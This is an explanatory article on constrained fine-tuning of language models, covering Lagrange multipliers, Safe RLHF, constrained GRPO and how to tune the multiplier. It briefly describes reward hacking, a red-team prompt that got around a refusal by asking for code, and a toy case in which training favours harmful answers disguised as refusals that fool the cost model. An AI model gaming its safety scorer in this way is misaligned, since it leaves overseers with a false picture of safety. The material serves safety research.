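# Constrained fine-tuning of language models for safety, length, adversarial robustness and reward hacking

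## What it means to fine-tune a language model under a constraint

Fine-tuning further trains a language model, which can already predict text, to answer questions, follow instructions or do a narrower task. Constrained fine-tuning aims to make the model as good as possible at its task while keeping a second quantity, such as the harmfulness or length of its answers, within a set limit. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, list four requirements that researchers have imposed as constraints: safety, length control, robustness to adversarial attacks (prompts written to make a model misbehave) and the avoidance of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task well.

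The usual alternative to a constraint is a fixed penalty. Developers multiply the unwanted quantity by a weight that they choose in advance and never adjust, then subtract the result from the training objective. This is simpler than a constraint and often good enough. Because a constraint is added to ordinary training methods, readers need to understand those methods before they can see what it changes.

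### The ordinary training methods

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss is the same as in the original training on raw text, except that it counts only the answer and not the prompt. The examples don't show the model which answers to avoid.

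In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. The standard method assumes that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. This causes problems when someone wants to put a limit on a score.

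Training then adjusts the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. The goal is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over prompts and the policy's own answers. π₀ is the reference model, normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, and without the KL term the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Strictly, the term is a penalty with a fixed weight β, though researchers often call it a KL constraint. The objective sets no explicit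 limit on drift.

Two algorithms are mainly used to maximise this objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers from the current policy and estimates, for each token, how much better or worse the answer turned out than expected. This difference is the advantage A, and the expectation comes from another learned network, the value function. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, but it clips the change. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. The token's gradient drops to zero once ρ rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the value function, which saves the memory that another copy of the model would take. It samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's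 advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Lambert also notes that PPO usually subtracts the KL term from the reward, while GRPO usually puts it in the loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning altogether. It rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution,

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

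where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Z is too expensive to estimate for a real language model, since it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt, Z cancels. What remains is a classification loss on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

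−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Their own experiments went up to models of 6 billion parameters.

### The general problem

Constrained fine-tuning keeps the RLHF objective and adds one line:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b.

Here c is the cost and b is the threshold. The cost might, for instance, be the output of a cost model, which is trained to score harmfulness and gives positive values to harmful text. A policy is feasible if it meets the limit, and a threshold is feasible if some policy can meet it. A lower limit, or floor, fits the same form with the signs flipped, so "usefulness at least 3" becomes "minus usefulness at most −3". If there are several requirements, each has its own constraint and threshold.

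The limit as written is an average constraint. It applies to the mean over all prompts and answers, so individual answers can exceed it. A pointwise constraint, which must hold for each prompt or training example separately, is stricter and needs other methods.

The reinforcement learning versions build on an older framework, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves through states by taking actions. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward at each step and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The constrained version adds a set of cost functions, each with a threshold. A policy is feasible if the expected discounted total of every cost stays at or below its threshold, and the task is to find the feasible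 policy with the highest expected reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this framework to language models in *Safe RLHF*, and as far as they knew they were the first to do so.

In standard RLHF, the prompt is the state and the entire answer is a single action. No next state follows, so there is nothing to discount and each sum over time has only one term. The constrained Markov decision process therefore reduces to the two-part problem above.

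### The multiplier

Lagrange's method turns the constrained problem into a sequence of unconstrained ones. It introduces a non-negative number λ, the multiplier, and combines objective and constraint in the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ(E[c] − b).

We then look for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy breaks the limit, E[c] − b is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is below the limit, E[c] − b is negative and L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the original objective.

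For any given λ, maximising L is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λc in place of r. (The threshold contributes λb, which is the same for every policy.) The exact solution therefore carries over:

π(y|x; λ) = π₀(y|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − λ c(x, y))/β ) / Z(x; λ).

Substituting this policy into L gives the dual function, which depends only on λ. It equals β E[log Z(x; λ)] + λb, where Z is the average of the exponential under the reference model. The dual function is convex, so it is easy to minimize by searching over one number per constraint.

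*Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states when minimising the dual function solves the constrained problem. Some policy must meet every constraint with room to spare, a condition called strict feasibility. The minimum of the dual function then equals the best value that any feasible policy can reach, and the policy formula at the minimising λ gives the solution. This result assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real network is more restricted.

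A primal-dual method alternates small steps rather than solving the dual exactly, which few people do in practice. It improves the model on r − λc, measures the mean cost E[c], then sets λ to max(0, λ + η(E[c] − b)), where η is a step size. λ rises while the model is too harmful and falls when the mean cost is below b.

### Three answers to one prompt

A small example illustrates all of this. For a single prompt, the reference model gives one of three answers with equal probability. The harmful answer has reward 2 and cost +1, the safe and useful answer has reward 1 and cost −1, and a refusal has reward 0 and cost −1. The harmful answer has the highest reward because reward measures only helpfulness, and detailed instructions for doing something dangerous are helpful to the person who asked for them. Let β = 1.

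When the model is tuned for helpfulness without a constraint, the three answers get weights e², e¹ and e⁰, or 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.67, double the 0.33 it had in the reference model.

Now suppose the mean cost must be at most −0.8. If the harmful answer has probability p, the mean cost is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p can be at most 0.10. With a multiplier λ, the weights of the harmful answer, the useful answer and the refusal become e^(2−λ), e^(1+λ) and e^λ. Setting the harmful answer's probability to 0.10 gives e^(2−2λ) = (e + 1)/9, so λ ≈ 1.44. The useful answer then has probability 0.66 and the refusal 0.24. Their ratio stays at e to 1 because they have the same cost.

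| Setting | λ | Harmful | Safe and useful | Refusal | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Tuned, no constraint | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Mean cost at most −0.8 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.24 | −0.80 |
| Reward doubled, λ left alone | 1.44 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.09 | −0.47 |
| Reward doubled, constraint solved again | 2.04 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.80 |

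The multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the threshold b tightens. Lowering b from −0.80 to −0.82, which reduces the harmful answer's maximum allowed probability from 0.10 to 0.09, lowers the best achievable objective by 0.029. That is close to the multiplier, 1.44, times the change in b, 0.02. The multiplier grows as the threshold tightens, reaching 1.82 at a harm rate of 5% and 2.64 at 1%.

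If the threshold is loosened to b = 0.5 instead, the unconstrained model already satisfies the constraint, with a mean cost of 0.33. The constraint therefore has no effect, and its multiplier is zero. This is an example of complementary slackness: at the solution, either the constraint holds with equality or its multiplier is zero (occasionally both). This condition provides a quick check on a finished training run. If the mean cost is well below the threshold but the multiplier is well above zero, the run has not converged, and the model is giving up helpfulness to be safer than the constraint requires.

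At the other end, b = −1 requires the harmful answer to have probability exactly zero. The exponential formula never gives zero, so no finite λ satisfies the constraint. Strict feasibility fails here because no policy has a mean cost below −1. With b = −1.1, no policy satisfies the constraint, and a primal-dual method would keep raising λ for as long as it ran.

### What a constraint offers over a hand-set weight

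In the example, a fixed penalty with weight 1.44 yields exactly the same policy as the constraint, but using the constraint doesn't require knowing that weight in advance.

The right weight also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a team retrains its reward model, or normalises the scores differently, and every reward doubles, to 4, 2 and 0. The answers are the same, but with the old weight of 1.44 the model now gives the harmful answer at a rate of 0.27, nearly three times the intended rate, and no error message appears. The constraint is still "mean cost at most −0.8". Solving the constrained problem again raises the multiplier to 2.04 and keeps the harmful answer at 0.10.

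Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between quantities rather than a level for any of them, and that its meaning depends on their scales. Developers who need a particular level must therefore find the coefficient by trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. In one of the paper's examples, a network had to have at least half of its weights at zero. A systematic search over coefficients took seven runs to get within a percentage point of that target, while a constrained method can do it in one.

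Another of their tests required a simple classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below and the six largest pushed it to 75% or above, so none landed on 70%. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 hit the target, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest. They concede in a footnote that a finer grid might well contain a working coefficient, so the comparison slightly overstates the multiplier's advantage. The classifiers are also much smaller than language models. The advantage is still plausible, because a badly chosen coefficient changes the problem being solved, whereas a poor step size slows the search for the right answer.

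Their more radical claim is that sometimes no coefficient works at all. The illustration is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The answer is x = arcsin ε. A penalised version, cos x + c sin x, has its minimum at π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the limit, and at 0 for every c above 1, which overshoots it at great cost. No weight finds the point in between, because both curves bend the wrong way. (Plain alternating updates of x and a multiplier fail on this problem too, and need damping before they converge.)

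How far this argument applies to language models is less clear. The fine-tuning problem is convex over probability distributions, so the right weight always recovers the solution, as it did with the three answers, but the problem is not convex over network parameters. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting gap between the dual optimum and the best the network can do is at most (M + β + M‖λ‖)ν, where M is the largest absolute value of the reward or constraints, ‖λ‖ is the total size of the multipliers at a slightly tightened version of the problem, and ν measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary distribution. Large models are flexible, so ν may be small, though it is hard to measure for any real network. The bound also loosens as the threshold gets stricter, because the multiplier grows. On this evidence, the impossibility argument looks weaker for language models than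 for deep learning in general, and the case for constraints rests mainly on the effort of tuning and on accountability.

Accountability may be the stronger of these. Someone can check whether a model meets a threshold, such as a mean cost of at most −0.8. Raising the threshold is a visible decision to accept more harm. Lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, can look like routine tuning.

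### What a constraint costs

Extra computing time is the smallest difficulty of fine-tuning under a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues measured the overhead of updating multipliers in two settings, and it was about 5% of a run in one and under 2% in the other.

The harder part is choosing a threshold in meaningful units. This is easy for length, which is counted in tokens, but a harmfulness model fitted only to comparisons has no natural zero, so a limit of −0.8 on its score would be arbitrary. Dai and colleagues therefore also have annotators label each answer as harmful (+1) or harmless (−1), and train the cost model to put its zero at the border between the two. Even then, the mean of a learned score is a loose guide to the number of harmful answers. In the three-answer example, the mean cost gives the harm rate because every cost is +1 or −1, but a real cost model gives graded scores,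 so many very safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

A constraint on the average cost can be satisfied even when some answers violate the limit. Dai and colleagues want a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt, but they constrain the expected cost instead because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stronger condition. Hounie and colleagues explain how the multipliers, or weights on the constraints, differ between methods. A fixed penalty has one weight chosen before training, an average constraint has one weight that training adjusts, and a pointwise constraint has a separate weight for each training example.

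The threshold may also be infeasible, and the limit can't be worked out in advance for a real model as it can with three answers. If the threshold is infeasible, the multiplier usually never stops growing, which at least gives a warning. With a fixed penalty, training converges to a policy that breaks the requirement, and there is no stated threshold to check it against.

Even when a constraint is feasible, the alternating updates may oscillate or diverge. A limit that holds on the training prompts also may not hold on new ones, although a penalty is no safer in that respect. A constraint is the wrong tool when no particular level matters. If shorter answers are just mildly preferable to longer ones, for example, any threshold is arbitrary. Ramirez and colleagues, who otherwise advocate constraints, recommend a penalty in such cases.

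### Four requirements, four kinds of limit

The four requirements differ in what they limit and in how easy the limit is to interpret. For safety, the representative method is Safe RLHF, which trains separate reward and cost models and adjusts a multiplier that balances them. For length, it is L3Ms (Lagrange large language models). Work on adversarial prompts makes robustness the objective instead and constrains the text to a minimum quality. To prevent reward hacking, the constraint limits the reward itself. A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want, and its proxy point is the value above which raising it makes the answers worse.

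| Requirement | Quantity to maximise | Quantity to limit | Units of the limit | Representative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Mean helpfulness, from a reward model | Mean harmfulness (ceiling) | Cost-model score, with zero at the border between harmless and harmful | Safe RLHF |
| Length control | Fit to the training answers | Mean answer length | Tokens | L3Ms |
| Robustness to adversarial prompts | Reliability under attack | Text quality (floor) | Share of comparisons in which judges prefer the text | Adversarial training with a quality floor |
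| Avoidance of reward hacking | True answer quality, pursued through proxy rewards | Each proxy reward, at its proxy point | That proxy's own score | Constrained RLHF with proxy points |

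## Training for helpfulness under a safety constraint with reinforcement learning

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues train a language model in rounds. In each round, annotators judge a new batch of the model's answers. The researchers fit a reward model and a cost model to those judgements, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model on both scores.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

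Annotators first check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Then they compare answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, they prefer a complete and well-organised reply for helpfulness and a refusal that mentions the legal risks for harmlessness.

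*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a large published dataset of this kind, with labels for almost 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs. Annotators judge the question and answer together, so an answer that turns a dangerous question in a safe direction counts as harmless. Annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was more harmful, so the safety labels are much more reliable than the rankings.

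The usual alternative is to ask annotators for one overall preference, which leaves each of them to decide how much harm a helpful answer may do. When Dai and colleagues tried this on their first-round answers, annotators agreed with each other 62% of the time, compared with 69% when judging helpfulness alone and 67% when judging safety alone. Conventional PPO training on the single preference made the model more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

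### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The reward model uses the ordinary comparison loss. The cost model's loss must also fix the zero of the score. Take two answers to a prompt, where annotators ranked y₁ as the more harmful. Let s₁ and s₂ be their labels, +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. The loss is

−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(y₂) ).

The first term is the usual comparison, and the other two set a cost of zero as the border between safe and harmful answers. Dai and colleagues explain these two terms by imagining an answer exactly on that border. A harmful answer should be rated more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe answer less harmful. σ(C) is then the estimated probability that an answer with cost C is harmful, which is 50% at C = 0.

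Suppose a harmful answer scores 3 and a safe one scores 1. The ranking is right, but the safe answer should score below zero, and the loss is 1.49. If both scores drop by 2, to 1 and −1, the comparison term stays at 0.13 while the sum of the sign terms shrinks, so the total loss falls to 0.75.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the ranking adds anything beyond a plain harm classifier, which also has a natural boundary. They replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per harm category, and used either the highest or the mean of the 14 probabilities as the cost. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca-7B, the model from which training started.

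| Signal used in training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, plus cost model with ranking and sign | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Reward model, plus highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Reward model, plus mean of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| One model of overall preference | 65.1% | 68.6% |

The mean does badly because it depends on how many categories an answer falls into, which is a poor measure of how harmful the answer is. An answer that certainly belongs to one category and no other gets a cost of only 1/14, or about 0.07, however harmful it is.

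### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues want every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they limit the mean cost instead. A limit on every answer is hard to enforce because reinforcement learning works with averages over sampled answers, and a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the same difficulty and notes that many later methods also limit the mean.

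The replacement constraint is E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0, so the threshold on the mean cost is b = −d. Averaging lets safe answers offset harmful ones, and a positive d partly compensates for this by lowering the threshold. If every harmful answer scored +5 and every safe one −5, up to half of the answers could be harmful with d = 0, but at most 20% with d = 3. Real scores are less uniform, so d alone doesn't determine the permitted rate of harmful answers.

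### The alternating updates

In each training step, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the finished answers. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each score. The policy update combines the two losses with weights of 1 and λ, and divides by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't produce huge steps.

This division would also weaken the KL penalty if the penalty sat entirely in the reward. Dai and colleagues therefore put half of it in the reward and half in the cost. Together they give a training signal of

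(r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π₀),

in which the weight on drift stays at β/2 whatever λ is. The reward's own weight shrinks as λ grows, so a high multiplier also ties the policy more tightly to the reference model. The recipe is therefore slightly different from the textbook Lagrangian, where the balance between reward and KL never changes. A further loss on the original instruction data helps the model retain its earlier training.

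After the policy update comes the multiplier. If m is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size, the rule is

λ ← λ · exp( αλ(m + d) ).

This is a gradient step on log λ rather than on λ. It keeps λ positive, but λ changes slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and a mean cost one point over the limit, one update raises λ by 4% if λ is 1, but by only 0.4% if λ is 0.1.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

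Alpaca-7B is Meta's LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on 52,000 instruction examples. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which makes comparisons between them informative. The first round drew most of its prompts from public safety datasets. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked. Many successful attacks exploited the model's tendency to follow instructions. For example, the first-round model wouldn't judge officials by race when asked directly, but it could be prompted to write a Python program that did.

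| Round | Threshold on mean cost | Starting λ | Cost model: ranking accuracy | Cost model: safe-or-unsafe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

Each round used the finished model from the round before as its reference model, so the KL penalty limited drift within a round but not over all three.

Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In pairwise comparisons by human judges, the final model gained 364 Elo points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268. Most of the safety improvement came in the first two rounds. By the third, the model was safe enough that training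 mainly raised the reward, as expected once a constraint is satisfied.

These effects are large, and the agreement between human and machine judges makes them more convincing. However, the evaluation prompts came from the team and included a held-out tenth of its red-team prompts, so the 2.45% figure is weak evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of attack. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because three rounds of fresh labels and red-teaming would probably have made the model much safer under a fixed penalty too.

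### Does the adaptive weight matter?

To isolate the effect of the constraint, Dai and colleagues also trained models on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. The three highest weights sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness, and the two lowest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

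The result is a little puzzling because, in theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should give the same policy as the constraint. Perhaps the right weight lay between the ones they tried. Or it may matter how the multiplier changes during training. A multiplier that starts high and later falls can remove harmful answers first and then improve the rest, which a short run at a constant weight may not do. The experiment is consistent with both explanations. It supports only the more modest claim that seven attempts at hand-tuning failed to match one adaptive run.

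*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the cost threshold but replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty, applied only when the mean cost of a batch exceeds the threshold. This removes one source of instability, but someone must again choose the penalty's weight.

Dai and colleagues cite Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, as an example of an approach that requires manual adjustment of the weights. None of the works discussed here documents a deployed commercial model trained under an explicit safety constraint. The safety results in these works all come from research models with at most 8 billion parameters.

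### Degrees of harm, and images

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) added three levels of severity to its harm labels, whereas a label of only safe or unsafe treats an insult and a plan for mass murder alike. A person can deal with minor harm alone, moderate harm calls for professionals or the authorities, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The dataset covers 19 harm categories and contains 265,000 question-answer pairs, which humans and AI labelled together.

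Researchers used Safe RLHF to train three generations of Alpaca, the largest with 8 billion parameters, with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. The trained models beat the models they started from on harmlessness in 87% to 94% of comparisons. Ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference reached 86% to 89%, so separating the judgements helped only modestly on this measure, and hardly at all for the oldest model.

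The severity levels are used to train a moderation model that filters unsafe text. They don't affect the constraint, because the cost model's loss uses only +1 and −1. A developer could in principle set a separate, stricter threshold for severe harm, but would first need a reliable way to detect it. The moderation model classified only 64% of the severe cases as severe.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, had to change the training method in two ways for models that process images as well as text. Annotators disagreed about whether an answer was safe because they looked at different parts of an image, so the team graded safety on a seven-point scale. Training was also unstable, and the model could collapse with the plain update of the multiplier λ. Capping λ fixed this.

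In their experiments, harm was much harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 55%, barely better than chance. The cost model needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach 79%. A team with a small labelling budget should probably spend most of it on harm comparisons.

On the team's own test prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, the constrained version of LLaVA-1.5-7B beat the original on safety 58% of the time and on helpfulness 77% of the time. A version trained with PPO on safety alone won 96% of the safety comparisons. The constraint only requires enough safety, so the lower win rate doesn't mean it failed. But win rates compare models without measuring how often either is harmful, so they can't establish whether the constrained model was safe enough.

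### Constrained GRPO

A constrained version of GRPO would avoid training two value functions, one for reward and one for cost. But the obvious implementation, which includes the penalty λc in the reward, weakens the effect of raising λ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and a larger λ also increases that standard deviation, so the division cancels part of the increase in the penalty.

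Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model for images and text, to assist with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives real help with the request. Subtracting the penalty λp leaves 1 − (1 + λ)p, and standardising the advantages cancels the factor 1 + λ. For example, four answers with p = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have standardised advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether λ is 0 or 5. In Han's runs, the multiplier λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with no benefit. The model gave harmful help on 10.2% of held-out adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% under ordinary GRPO with no limit.

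Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) analyse the general problem in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. When reward and cost differ, the shared denominator doesn't cancel λ completely, but changing one multiplier changes the weight of every other term. They therefore standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers. Their costs are 0 or 1 for each attempt, so the threshold is a permitted rate of violations, which is much easier to interpret than a score of −3. They tested the method on a grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, but not on harmful text. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since applied it to robot control.

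GRPO has another weakness in safety training, unrelated to multipliers. It learns from differences between the answers in a group, so it learns nothing when they are all equally safe or equally harmful. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that this happens more often as reasoning models become consistent, even when they are consistently unsafe. Han avoided the problem by selecting prompts that drew both harmful and harmless answers from the original model. Only 130 of 598 candidates did, and 120 of those became the harmful half of the training set.

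### When the cost model is wrong

The constraint limits the harm rate estimated by the cost model, so errors in the estimate shift the true rate away from the intended limit. The simplest error is a constant bias. If the cost model overstates the harm rate by b on average and the multiplier settles above zero, the true rate ends up at ε − b instead of the intended ε. If the cost model understates harm, b is negative and the true rate is too high. A cost model can have this bias even if it ranks answers perfectly.

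Han's scorer, a 4-billion-parameter model used without further training, put the refusal rate on harmless prompts at 18% when the true rate was 2%. Because the limit was 10%, the multiplier on refusals kept rising even though the true rate was already below the limit, and this worked against the limit on harm. Han then labelled a sample of training answers and used the labels to correct the scores that the multiplier and penalty used. With separately standardised advantages, held-out harm averaged over three runs fell from 7.6% with uncorrected scores to 4.8% with corrected ones. About 200 labels per question were enough. The drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests than with ordinary GRPO (4.0% against 1.3% on 100 held-out prompts), though Han reports at most 2% on a larger set of 400.

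Even with a well-calibrated scorer, the harm rate on new prompts can exceed the limit. When Han set limits of 20%, 10% and 5%, the harm rate on held-out attacks was 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Harm fell as the limit tightened, but it stayed above the 5% limit.

Errors that differ from answer to answer are more dangerous, because training shifts probability toward answers whose cost is underestimated. The earlier example, with a harmful answer, a useful one and a refusal, shows this if we add a fourth answer that is just as harmful but looks like a refusal. Its reward is 2, and the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of −1. All four answers are equally likely before tuning, and tuning for helpfulness alone raises the probability of each harmful answer to 0.40. Requiring a mean cost of at most −0.8 lowers the openly harmful answer to 0.10, as intended, but raises the disguised one to 0.60. By the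 cost model's scores, the limit is met and 10% of answers are harmful, but 70% actually are.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. The closest evidence in Safe RLHF is a failure that Dai and colleagues call partial harmfulness. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model began and ended its answer with a refusal but discussed knives and guns in between. A policy would produce such an answer if it had learned that refusals lower the cost wherever they appear. But Dai and colleagues give no cost score for the answer, and they regard such cases as a stage on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless, so the failure may have been due to incomplete training.

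A cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe, with zero as the boundary. The model was released, so its errors can also affect other projects. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses it to train a language model with 70 million parameters.

Safe RLHF's main protection is to fit a new cost model each round, after collecting human labels on the latest policy's answers, including answers to attacks that succeeded. If the policy has learned to give unsafe answers that the cost model scores as safe, annotators have a chance to notice and correct the scores. A team that downloads a cost model and trains against it once doesn't get this correction.

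## Setting the multiplier and recognising when training goes wrong

A successful run needs an accurate cost model, and training must also find the right multiplier while the language model is still changing. The update rule given earlier, λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[c] − b)), requires choosing a step size η, and most problems come from how η compares with the speed at which the language model learns.

### Step size

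In the earlier three-answer example, the mean cost had to be at most −0.8 (10% harmful answers), and the right multiplier was 1.44. If λ starts at 0 with η = 0.5, and the model reaches its optimum for the current λ before each update, the multiplier goes 0, 0.57, 0.86, 1.02, and reaches 1.36 after ten updates, with about 11% harmful answers. Near the solution, the mean cost falls by about 0.36 per unit of λ, so each update closes about 0.36η of the remaining gap between λ and 1.44, or 18% when η = 0.5.

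If η is above about 5.6, each update overshoots by more than the gap it was correcting, and λ never settles. With η = 6, λ ends up alternating between 1.22 and 1.79, and the share of harmful answers between 15% and 5%.

In real training, the model only partly adapts to each new λ, so even small steps in λ are risky. Suppose the model starts at the reference model, and each update moves its log-probabilities a tenth of the way to the optimum for the current λ. With the same η = 0.5, more than 10% of answers remain harmful for the first 13 updates. λ grows throughout and peaks at 2.2, after which the harmful share drops to 5% before it rises again. Because the model responds slowly, λ keeps rising after the penalty is already high enough. Near the solution, the swings disappear only if η is below about 0.07.

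If η is very small, though, the model spends longer over the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly permits violations and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. Updating the model several times per multiplier update brings training closer to the idealised case. Zhang and colleagues take this furthest by nearly solving the model's optimisation problem for every value of λ, which takes a lot of compute for a large network.

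### Starting value, cap and noise

*LOCU* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several constraints, reports that training is also sensitive to the multiplier's starting value. The multiplier usually starts at zero, so the first updates train for reward alone, and the model may become more harmful before the penalty builds up. In the slow-learning version of the example, the harmful share rises from 33% to 39% before it falls.

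Finding a plausible fixed weight first and letting the multiplier adapt from there can be quicker. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* starts with a model already trained at λ = 2 and adds an adaptive stage of only 20 steps, with 16 examples per batch, which took under an hour. λ rose at first because the cost was over the threshold, then fell once the cost dropped below it.

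Some teams cap λ to stop it from growing without bound. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* proves that restricting λ to a bounded range leaves the problem unchanged if the range contains the right multiplier. If the right multiplier is above the cap, λ stays at the cap and the model keeps breaking the limit. With a cap of 1 in the three-answer example, 21% of answers remain harmful however long training runs.

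Batch noise moves λ even when nothing is wrong. At exactly the permitted harm rate, the measured mean cost of 16 answers has a standard deviation of 0.15, which is large next to a limit of −0.8. A moving average, as in Safe RLHF, smooths out this noise but delays the multiplier's response, which makes swings more likely.

*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) recommends a different precaution, using the same cost estimate to update both the model and the multiplier. The simplest way to do this is to update the multiplier with the value function's estimate instead of the measured cost. If that estimate is biased, however, training brings the estimated cost to the limit rather than the true cost.

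### The scale of reward and cost

Rescaling the cost changes which step sizes are safe. If a new cost model doubles every score and the team doubles the threshold to match, the right multiplier halves and every measured violation doubles. The largest stable η therefore falls by a factor of four, from 5.6 to 1.4 in the example. A step size copied from another project may be unusable simply because that project scaled its costs differently.

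The distortion that combined standardisation causes in GRPO is also visible in training curves. In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the weights on the reward and constraints always summed to one, so no multiplier could grow without bound. With combined standardisation, the constraint on staying within the drivable area received nearly all the weight, yet the model still missed its 99% target. Progress along the route kept improving even though it now had almost no weight. With each signal standardised separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps.

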